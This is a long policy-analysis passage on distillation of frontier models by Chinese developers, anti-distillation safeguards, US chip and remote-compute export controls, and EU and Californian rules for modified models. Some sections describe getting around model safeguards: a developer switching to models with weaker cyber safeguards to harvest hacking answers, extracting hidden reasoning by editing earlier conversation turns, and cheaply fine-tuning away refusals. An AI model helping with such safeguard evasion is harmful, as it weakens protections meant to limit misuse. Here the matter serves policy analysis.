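The Chinese government encourages distillation, partly to make AI cheap enough for factories, but the documents contain no instruction for companies to distil American models. They also can't be used to work out what share of a leading model's ability comes from a foreign teacher model, because academic papers describe only the projects that researchers were willing to publish.

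Reuters' sources disagreed about why Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. A US official said Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one of several, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The history of the gap between American and Chinese models doesn't show how much distillation helped to narrow it. SCSP's chart, which uses Epoch AI's index, shows the American lead shrinking from about 26 points in September 2023 to about three in January 2025, then growing to nine by November 2025. The lead therefore shrank before any of the campaigns that Anthropic counted in the spring and summer of 2026. But the agencies say that the extraction began by late 2024 at the latest and helped DeepSeek train R1, the model that brought the gap down to three points. SCSP acknowledges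 that benchmark scores can't separate the effect of distillation from that of good engineering.

Epoch AI's April analysis comes closest to an estimate. Epoch compared models distilled from R1 with undistilled models that reached similar scores. Distillation appeared to cut the pre-training compute needed several-fold for GPQA and by a factor of hundreds or more for MATH. These savings apply to narrow skills. For broader ability, Epoch cites Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Olmo 3's developers combined distillation with other improvements, so distillation contributed at most a sixfold saving.

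The delay model used earlier to explain the lag can turn such savings into months. If distillation makes a follower's compute go *d* times as far, stopping it completely would widen the effective gap from *k* to *kd*. The lag would grow by

ln(kd) / (ln r + ln g) − ln k / (ln r + ln g) = ln d / (ln r + ln g).

As before, *g* is the yearly growth in training compute, here 2.5-fold, and *r* is the yearly improvement in efficiency.

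| Saving from distillation (d) | Extra lag if r = 3 | Extra lag if r = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4.1 months | 2.6 months |
| 3-fold | 6.5 months | 4.1 months |
| 6-fold | 10.7 months | 6.7 months |

A complete stop might therefore add three to eleven months to the lag, which has mostly been measured at four to eight months. The added delay is more likely to be in the lower half of its range, because sixfold is an upper limit. A partial stop would add less. Developers would also keep the answers they had already collected, and they could still train on the outputs of open-weight models, which nobody can stop them from using.

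There is also good evidence that developers' own engineering matters. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more of their compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would hardly need to do if they were simply copying. Developers can also rebuild an invention from a few public hints. Before the details of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, were public, a small academic team built a system that came fairly close to it. The team's system scored about 80% on one measure of accuracy, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2.

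The official and the insiders disagree less than they seem to. Distillation could be followers' largest single advantage over leaders and still explain only part of their progress, because even a sixfold saving doesn't make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

### Making models harder to copy

Anthropic looks for unusual patterns in the requests it receives, such as hundreds of coordinated accounts sending tens of thousands of variations on an ordinary question about data analysis. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, about 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or roughly 850 each. Anthropic's classifiers can block such requests, and the company then bans the accounts. It also shares information with other AI companies and cloud providers.

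Banning accounts achieved little on its own. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. A single reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect other people's conversations with Claude and GPT.

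Anthropic therefore also tries to make Claude's answers less useful to developers who train on them. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is valuable training material because it shows each step towards a solution. Claude now gives customers only a summary of its reasoning. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new API accounts from altering earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to extract Claude's full reasoning.

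Safeguards against misuse can also protect against copying. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to collect Fable's answers to hacking problems but gave up because of Fable's cyber safeguards. Zhipu's employees then switched to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. GLM-5.3 came out in August with the ability to build exploits unaided. If Anthropic's account is right, its safeguards protected Fable's answers but didn't stop Zhipu from building a model with hacking skills. Anthropic also saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, so GLM-5.3 apparently matched Mythos Preview's best-known ability without learning directly from that model.

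These defences also burden honest customers. Anthropic may ask customers to prove their identity if their account shows signs of resale or appears to operate from an unsupported country, and it bans those who don't. Students, start-ups and security researchers face stricter checks because fraudsters often used the programmes meant for them. Summaries make it harder for customers to work out why a model got something wrong. Developers with new accounts may also have to rewrite programs that save money by editing long conversations.

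Anthropic says it wants to limit copying without making its products worse for legitimate users. Outsiders can't tell how well it has managed this without knowing how many legitimate users have lost access by mistake.

### Did the safeguards delay GLM-5.5?

Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. Two people told Reuters for an article published on 26 November that the model was late, and one of them said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. Zhipu was then hoping to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, according to the article, which The Business Times carried as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

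This is the best public evidence that efforts to stop distillation have slowed anyone down, but it is weak. Two people confirmed the delay, but only one, speaking anonymously, gave the cause, and described it as partial. Zhipu did not immediately comment. Someone close to a late project might also prefer to blame American safeguards rather than its engineers' mistakes. Other articles about the delay don't add independent confirmation. For example, KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) relies on the German news site heise, which relied on Reuters and The Information.

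The model's size is another likely cause of the delay. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion weights, four times as many as the 750-billion-weight model that Zhipu had been building on. Larger models take more compute to train, and training problems are common at a new scale. The new American rule on overseas data centres is a less likely explanation for the first delay, because it took effect only on 19 November. But Reuters' source said the rule could push the release into early 2027 or later.

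Zhipu also launched GLM-5.4 that week, on 23 November. It still has 750 billion weights but uses a new design, which Zhipu says lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If that is true, Zhipu's users got much of what they would have expected from GLM-5.5 in the month they expected it. Companies tend to overstate how good their own models are, and Zhipu is continuing with GLM-5.5, which suggests it expects the larger model to be better. Even so, the delay of one model cannot be counted as an equal delay in what Chinese models can do. Zhipu had released GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August, so it was still launching a new model every two or three months.

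The delay from the original November target to the end of December is one or two months, and it is unknown how much of that the safeguards caused. A delay of this length would be consistent with the lower end of the calculation above if the safeguards had stopped only some of the copying, but projects also often run this late for ordinary reasons.

Moonshot's experience supports the idea that the safeguards work, but doesn't show that they cause much delay. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed its work, but didn't say by how much. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that Moonshot responded by collecting answers from Google's and Meta's models instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Google's and Meta's latest releases had made them attractive substitutes. All four companies would need strong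 safeguards at the same time to keep Moonshot from finding a good model to learn from. Moonshot fears a much longer delay, of six months or more between major models, if it loses the overseas computing power it uses to train them.

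## American controls on chips and rented computing power

Moonshot could replace Anthropic's answers with Google's, but it has no comparable substitute for Nvidia's chips. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. The controls target companies that might train a rival to the leading American models. But nearly all the best open-weight models are Chinese, so anything that slows training in China also delays the models everyone else can download.

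### Why chips are easier to control than weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them almost for free, whereas a frontier developer needs tens of thousands of physical chips. An eight-chip Nvidia server weighs more than 100 kilograms, and a large cluster needs so much electricity and cooling that it is hard to hide. A government that misses one shipment of chips can still stop later ones, but it cannot stop weights from spreading once a developer has published them.

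Few companies can make these chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. American export controls cover chips from Taiwan through the "foreign direct product rule", which extends the controls to some goods made abroad with American technology.

The weak point of chip controls is that developers can buy computing power over the internet from a data centre without having the chips themselves. An engineer in Beijing, for example, can train a model on chips in Malaysia.

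### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, says the controls aim to restrict China's ability to buy and make advanced chips. It has revised the controls repeatedly since 2022, sometimes loosening them.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Exporters need licences to send advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China | Tighter |
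| October 2023 | The rules extend to chips that Nvidia had weakened to fit under the first limits, and to more equipment | Tighter |
| November 2023 | Exporters need licences to supply Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries | Tighter |
| December 2024 | The rules extend to the fast memory that AI chips need | Tighter |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule requires licences for chips worldwide and for some closed models' weights | Tighter on paper |
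| April to July 2025 | The government blocks sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip for China, then agrees to license them | Tighter, then looser |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it won't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| January 2026 | BIS starts to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | Suppliers need licences for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | Tighter |

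Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* notes that the 2023 equipment rules covered China and 21 other countries under an American arms embargo. In December 2024, the government said it wanted to delay China's advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024).

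Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse any application to sell a chip like the H200 to China. It then relaxed this policy, with conditions that included proof of sufficient supply in the United States, independent testing there, and checks on who would use the chips remotely (Baker McKenzie, 2026, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). The relaxation seems to have had little effect. By December Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under these licences and told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the previous quarter (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

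Dropping the AI Diffusion Rule caused confusion about which chip sales still needed licences. Quartz (2026) describes concerns that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to obtain Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licences. BIS responded in May 2026 with guidance that these sales had needed licences all along. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) traces that requirement to the 2023 rules, which BIS had never suspended. Some exporters may still have acted for a year as if those rules were suspended.

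### The rule on overseas data centres

A data centre with no Chinese owner could also legally buy Nvidia's chips and rent them to a Chinese company that wasn't allowed to buy them itself. The Commerce Department's long-standing advice that cloud services aren't exports extended to rented computing power, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

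A rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, requires a supplier to get a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre providing "a significant volume of computing power" to companies headquartered, or with a parent headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The bureau will consider applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban.

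The licence requirement applies to the chips rather than to the rental contract. This probably makes the rule easier to defend in court than the June order on Fable 5, which treated the use of a model as an export.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) puts the limit at roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

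A rough calculation shows what a developer could do with that many. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. If the developer gets 40% of that in practice, 750 chips perform about

750 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second.

Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, a run that would take these chips about seven months. Training GPT-5, which a speculative estimate puts at 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, would take them about seven years. A Chinese developer can therefore stay below the limit and still run experiments, fine-tune models or slowly train one like Kimi K2.5, but it could not train a current frontier model in any useful time.

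The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones that share work as a unit, so a developer could apparently rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites. This would be a poor way to train one large model but would suit separate experiments, which use most of the computing power at some Chinese developers.

Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the rule's start, to get a licence. The rule also covers data centres that bought chips for other customers and later start renting them to Chinese ones. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable, so operators may challenge them.

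Another part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports.

The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export category for closed models' weights. American export law now addresses rented chips more closely than it did a year earlier, but it no longer has a category specifically for the models trained on them.

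### How the government could enforce it

Suppliers and data centres have to do most of the checking themselves, and must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. Anthropic's accusation that MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company suggests how difficult this will be. The Business Times also cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. A data centre that checked only the name on the contract might not have discovered Alibaba's involvement.

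Data centres have some advantages over a model provider. Anthropic faced tens of thousands of small accounts, while a developer that wants thousands of chips for several months has to sign a large contract. Few data centres can supply that many chips, and the size of the bill alone should attract attention.

The government also gets information from the monthly reports that American companies must file if they want the exemption for the five countries (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). These reports help only if someone can check them. The rule also exempts systems that recommend products or videos, but the same chips can train a language model at other times.

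The government can also require exporters to verify where a chip is. One way is to send the chip a message from a server at a known location and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a genuine reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server and can't be in mainland China. The check doesn't show who is using the chip, so it can expose smuggling but not rental.

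Faisal reports that Nvidia will require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track its processors for American government audits.

The government can't repossess chips that are already abroad. Its main threat against a data centre is to withhold future chips, which matters most to companies that plan to expand. BIS says it may also impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, or lower their standing in the export-control system.

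### Chip measures in the defence bill

BIS could withdraw the November rule as easily as it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. Congress is trying to put stricter controls into law by adding three acts to the defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century.

| Act | Main provisions | Route it targets |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restricts remote access, and gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Purchase and rental |
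| Chip Security Act | Makes the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for exported AI chips | Smuggling |
| MATCH Act | Restricts the sale and servicing of foreign chipmaking equipment and gives allies 150 days to adopt matching rules | Chinese chipmaking |

As of 9 December 2026, none of the three acts was law. The day before, negotiators had released a bill text that included all three, but the House Rules Committee had yet to consider it and both chambers still had to vote (Techkoll, 2026, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*). Members of both parties supported the package. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes some of the momentum to criticism over whether Nvidia's leaders had complied with export law. In July, when lawmakers moved to add the acts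 to the bill, China objected that such controls threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Blackwell chips are one generation newer than the H200. By the time an 18-month ban ends, Nvidia will probably have an even newer generation, so the ban could keep Chinese buyers a generation behind without cutting them off permanently.

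The Chip Security Act may take longer to have an effect. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines a March version that gave the Commerce Department up to a year to require security mechanisms and let it choose between several kinds, including location checks and "periodic" audits of data centres. Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, points out that inspections work much better when they are unannounced, because an operator with advance notice can move chips it shouldn't have. The final text may differ on the deadline and the mechanisms.

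An earlier draft of the MATCH Act banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China. After negotiations, the bill would instead require them to get American permission. ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China, which helps explain why the provision was contentious.

### Evidence of shortages in China

Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest for AI. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips need more energy for the same work.

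This comparison covers only one pair of sites, and a Chinese developer may also have Nvidia chips elsewhere. It is most useful for estimating what China can build from its own chips, and so what its developers could fall back on if they lost foreign ones. The 14-fold disadvantage is close to the roughly 11-fold gap in training compute between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5.

Chinese developers have described the gap as a problem. Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, as saying the truth may be that "the gap is actually widening" between American and Chinese AI. He may have been speaking candidly or appealing for support from investors and the Chinese government.

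In November, The Business Times carried a Reuters report, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses all overseas computing power. Moonshot had recently cancelled a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips at an Indonesian data centre, according to The News International. At a recent rental price of $7.19 an hour for Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, that sum would rent about 2,400 chips for a year, well above the new limit.

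Doubling the time between releases would add three months to the average lag, not six, if each new model came as close to the frontier as before. Users would on average have a model that was six months old instead of three. Less computing power would probably also make each model weaker, which would increase the lag further. But Moonshot's estimate assumes a complete loss of access, while the rule allows licences and does not cover smaller rentals. The estimate is also a forecast by a company that wants the rule removed.

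The rental market may have reacted sooner than the developers. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese demand, and that the price of renting a B300 had fallen 7% since the end of October. The News International reported that Nvidia had also halted server shipments to four of the five newly restricted countries. The price drop could have other causes, but the search for replacement customers suggests that Chinese demand was important to these data centres.

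### How Chinese developers got around the controls

Chinese developers bought some of their chips legally. DeepSeek trained V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 limits and could sell it in China until the rules changed a year later. Companies could therefore stockpile chips between the two rounds of controls, and those chips remained useful for years. As the chips age, they become less useful for training the newest models, but companies can still use them to run models for customers.

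Other chips arrived illegally. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that smugglers were bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China. Stan names a Singapore company, Megaspeed, that American officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. These accounts show that smuggling happens but give little evidence of its scale. A few hundred chips could support a research group, but a frontier training run would need many more, and a supply that large would be easier to notice.

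Developers also need less computing power than they used to. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train its R1 reasoning model, and guesses that OpenAI used ten times as many for o1, an earlier model. A shortage of computing power gives developers a strong reason to look for more efficient methods. But American companies can adopt the same methods, so greater efficiency doesn't necessarily bring Chinese developers closer to the frontier.

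Huawei's chips are a growing alternative to Nvidia's. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026) reports that, according to DeepSeek, Huawei's Ascend 950 already handles substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model. Answering users' requests is easier to move to a new chip than training, which requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks. Using Ascend chips to answer requests still helps with training indirectly, because it frees Nvidia chips for other work.

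DeepSeek also made it easier for other companies to switch from Nvidia's chips by publishing its code. Developers stay with those chips partly because of Nvidia's software, and each working alternative gives them less reason to stay.

### How much of the lag comes from the controls?

In recent measurements, Chinese models have mostly been four to eight months behind American ones, and the gap hasn't grown dramatically since the chip controls began. This is equally consistent with controls that do almost nothing and controls that have stopped China from catching up, since nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without them.

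People who favour the controls would have expected China to catch up by now without them, because it has many good researchers and abundant electricity. They can also point out that some Chinese companies rent chips in Indonesia or buy smuggled ones, which they wouldn't do if they could get equally good chips at home. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026) says that data suggest the controls have widened the gap in computing power, but Introl sells data-centre services, and a wider gap doesn't by itself show that the controls caused it.

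Controls can cause a large delay even when the remaining lag is short, because the delay should be measured against where Chinese models would have been without them. Sceptics instead measure the gap to the frontier after the same four years, and find Chinese models only months behind, sometimes at a much lower price. If the aim was to keep frontier AI out of China, they can reasonably call that a poor result.

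Differences in companies' budgets make the effect of the controls harder to isolate. Zhipu and MiniMax spend far less than Anthropic, so they couldn't have matched its computing power even if Nvidia had been free to sell them any chip. For richer companies such as Alibaba, chip supply is more likely to be the limit.

The delay formula from earlier in this reference shows how much depends on the missing comparison. Let *k* be the American advantage in training compute as it is, and *k*₀ what it would have been without controls. The controls then account for

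ln(k / k₀) / (ln r + ln g)

years of the lag, where *r* and *g* are the yearly growth factors for efficiency and training compute. The table uses k = 11, r = 3 and g = 2.5.

| American advantage without controls (k₀) | Delay due to controls, in months |
|---|---|
| 11-fold | 0 |
| 8-fold | 2 |
| 5-fold | 5 |
| 3-fold | 8 |

Today's observed gap is elevenfold in every row, so measuring it more precisely wouldn't help choose between the rows. The first row seems unlikely, because Moonshot was prepared to spend $150 million on chips it couldn't buy for itself. The last row requires Chinese developers to have nearly four times the computing power they have now, and some would struggle to pay for it. A delay of two to five months is a reasonable guess, but it rests on judgement about *k*₀ rather than on data.

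Epoch AI guesses, with little confidence, that the gap in ability has stayed about the same because the overall gap in computing power has too. This would explain a steady lag, but not why the computing gap is steady. In its data, the gap in training compute has grown somewhat, but the best models aren't always the ones trained with the most compute, and reasoning models changed everyone's results at about the same time as they spread.

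Changes in the rules are a better test of whether rented chips matter than the average lag. If Chinese releases slow down after February 2027, when existing data centres will need licences, that would be evidence that rented chips mattered. But American developers were also making distillation harder in the same months. DeepSeek's researchers estimated in October that losing distillation entirely would increase their lag to nine months, from between three and six, according to The News International. A slowdown in 2027 could therefore come from either restriction. The evidence for rented chips would be stronger if companies that had rented many chips abroad slowed down more than companies that hadn't.

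### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Huang told senators that China should be able to buy older generations of American chips so that it stays dependent on American technology. His company, Nvidia, has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but it has some force. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia may buy from Huawei instead, and their money helps Huawei develop better chips. DeepSeek has published code for Huawei's Ascend chips, which a company has less reason to write when it can buy as many Nvidia chips as it likes. If this continues, the United States may lose both chip sales to China and the ability to restrict China's computing power later.

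One reply is that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand. More orders can't increase its output quickly if Chinese factories lack the necessary machines and memory. The United States has restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022 and of this memory since December 2024. While the shortage lasts, each Nvidia chip sold to China mostly adds to the country's total computing power instead of replacing a Huawei chip, which someone will still buy. The reply depends on the equipment controls working, which is why supporters of the chip ban also want the MATCH Act.

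Chinese dependence is also less useful than Huang's argument suggests. It gives the United States influence only if China believes that supplies could stop, and that belief also persuades a government to build its own industry. China was subsidising domestic chipmakers long before October 2022. After several reversals of American policy, a Chinese developer would be unwise to rely on Nvidia even if sales resumed.

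Both sides could be right about different periods. Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese AI is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, because China can't expand its chip production fast enough. It is much less certain about the longer term. The controls may therefore gain time now but make later controls less effective.

The value of that time depends partly on how the leaders use it. Epoch AI points out that companies with more computing power can run more AI systems to speed up their own research. If that advantage becomes large, a lead of a few months could grow even if the gap in computing power stays constant. If it stays small, the controls could gain the United States only a few months, while China eventually develops a strong chip industry of its own.

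## European and Californian rules for modified models

American export controls use computing power to determine which chips a Chinese company may buy or rent, while European and Californian rules use it to determine which developers must assess and report the risks of their models. Most of these duties fall on the original developer, usually a large company that can afford to test a model and fix it before release. If someone else then changes the model, the original test results may no longer apply.

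*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that a developer who modifies a model can increase its risk, even by accident, by making it more capable or weakening its safeguards. That developer may know too little about the original model to judge the result, and the original developer can't predict every change others will make.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

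The European Union's AI Act calls a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market the model's "provider". Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to document them for regulators and for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally count a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) to train and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text.

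Providers have more duties if their model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass that threshold, which can be before training starts. They must also test the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A provider can seek an exception by arguing that its model isn't among the most advanced, but not by citing its safeguards. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

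Providers that publish a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to write the documentation or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They still need the copyright policy and the data summary. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, or to licences that restrict use above a certain scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3 doesn't seem to qualify, because its large-scale users need a commercial licence.

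The presumption covers GPT-5 but not the open-weight Kimi K2.5, according to Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute. Moonshot doesn't have to assess Kimi K2.5's systemic risks under the Act unless the Commission designates the model.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version. In its guidelines, the European Commission says this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of such a change, it uses the criterion

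compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model.

The threshold is relative because training on a given amount of text takes more compute for a larger model. With a fixed threshold, people who modify large models would become providers after training on much less text than people who modify small ones.

If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other.

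A modifier who becomes a provider usually has to document only the change and the new training data. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the European Commission and assess and reduce risk.

Customers who fine-tune a model through its provider's service may not count as modifiers. The guidelines say this may depend on who controls the weights, and the provider controls them in a service like OpenAI's.

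The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Their one-third criterion is indicative, so a smaller change could still count as significant. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, however, modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute.

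### A worked example

Suppose that a company trains a model with 250 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per weight per token:

6 × (2.5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The Act presumes that this model has systemic risk. A modifier who uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for training on about 6.7 trillion tokens, becomes a provider. The table applies the same formula to three modifications.

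| Modification | Tokens | FLOP | Share of original compute | New provider? | Likely change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | 1 million | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 0.000005% | No | Large |
| Adding specialist biology texts | 305 million | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.0015% | No | Possibly large |
| Continued training on general text in more languages | 7 trillion | 1.05 × 10²⁵ | 35% | Yes | Probably smaller |

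(O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens in their longest attack on models with filtered training data, though those models were much smaller.)

At $5 per chip-hour and the speed assumed earlier for Nvidia's H100, removing the refusals would cost about $5 in computing and the continued training about $36 million. The criterion therefore picks out expensive modifications, which aren't necessarily the dangerous ones.

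The one-third threshold can also miss large gains in ability. DeepSeek needed only about a quarter more training compute to get from V3 to V3.2, so another company making the same improvement to V3 would have stayed below the threshold. On Epoch AI's general index, that gain was larger than the gap between open-weight and closed models in early 2026.

The original provider of a model with systemic risk still has to assess and reduce the risks, so Gomes is only partly right, for these models, to call the treatment of cheap modifications a "regulatory blind spot". According to the guidelines, duties shift to a modifier above the threshold because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This implies that a provider can be expected to foresee some smaller changes, and removing refusals is among the easiest to foresee.

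The gap is more serious for models below 10²⁵ FLOP that the Commission hasn't designated, because neither the original provider nor someone who makes a small modification has to assess systemic risk. This can be true even when the modification takes the model past 10²⁵. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another adds 2 × 10²⁴. The Commission's method counts the compute behind existing weights, so the new version has a total of 1.1 × 10²⁵. But the original model was below the threshold and the second company added only 22%, so neither company has the extra duties under the compute criteria alone. The Commission could still designate the model or treat the change as significant despite its size.

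The rules also don't cover a criminal who modifies a model and keeps it private, because providers have duties only for models they place on the market.

### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists its main changes, including later deadlines for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, and a ban on tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. None of the changes it lists affects the duties for general-purpose models, and the Commission was still using the one-third criterion in April.

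The 10²⁵ presumption has also stayed the same, although experts and EU governments have urged the Commission to update it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. A higher threshold would let regulators concentrate on fewer models, but it would also exempt more open-weight models from risk assessment.

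The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The maximum is whichever amount is higher, so a small company that became a provider by modifying a model could face a fine larger than its annual revenue. The Commission can also order a recall, but that wouldn't remove copies of an open-weight model people had already downloaded. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

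A modifier may also have duties under the separate rules for high-risk AI systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, someone who modifies such a system can become its provider. These rules depend on what the system is for, so they could apply even to a modification that takes little compute. Most of them won't take effect until December 2027 or August 2028.

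### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have applied to "covered models" that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a fine-tuned version of a covered model would have become a covered model in its own right if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

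For an original model trained with just over 10²⁶ operations, the Californian threshold is close to the EU's one-third criterion, but it stays fixed as models get larger. If the original model took 10²⁷ operations, a modifier would reach the EU threshold at 3.3 × 10²⁶ operations and the Californian one at one-eleventh of that.

Versions with less fine-tuning were "covered model derivatives". The term also covered unmodified copies and copies altered in other ways, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In its analysis of an earlier version of the bill, a California State Assembly committee counted removing safeguards as a modification.

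California's SB 1047 would have required the original developer of a covered model to take reasonable care to prevent the model or its derivatives from causing or enabling "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. This duty included taking precautions against cheap modifications, such as the removal of refusals. The state's attorney general could have sought damages from developers who failed to take such care. Developers would therefore have had a strong reason to test a model against hostile fine-tuning before publishing its weights, or not to publish them.

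The bill also required developers to be able to fully shut down a covered model before they began training it. The final version limited this requirement to models and derivatives under the developer's control. A company that published weights would therefore not have had to shut down copies on other people's computers, which it could not have done.

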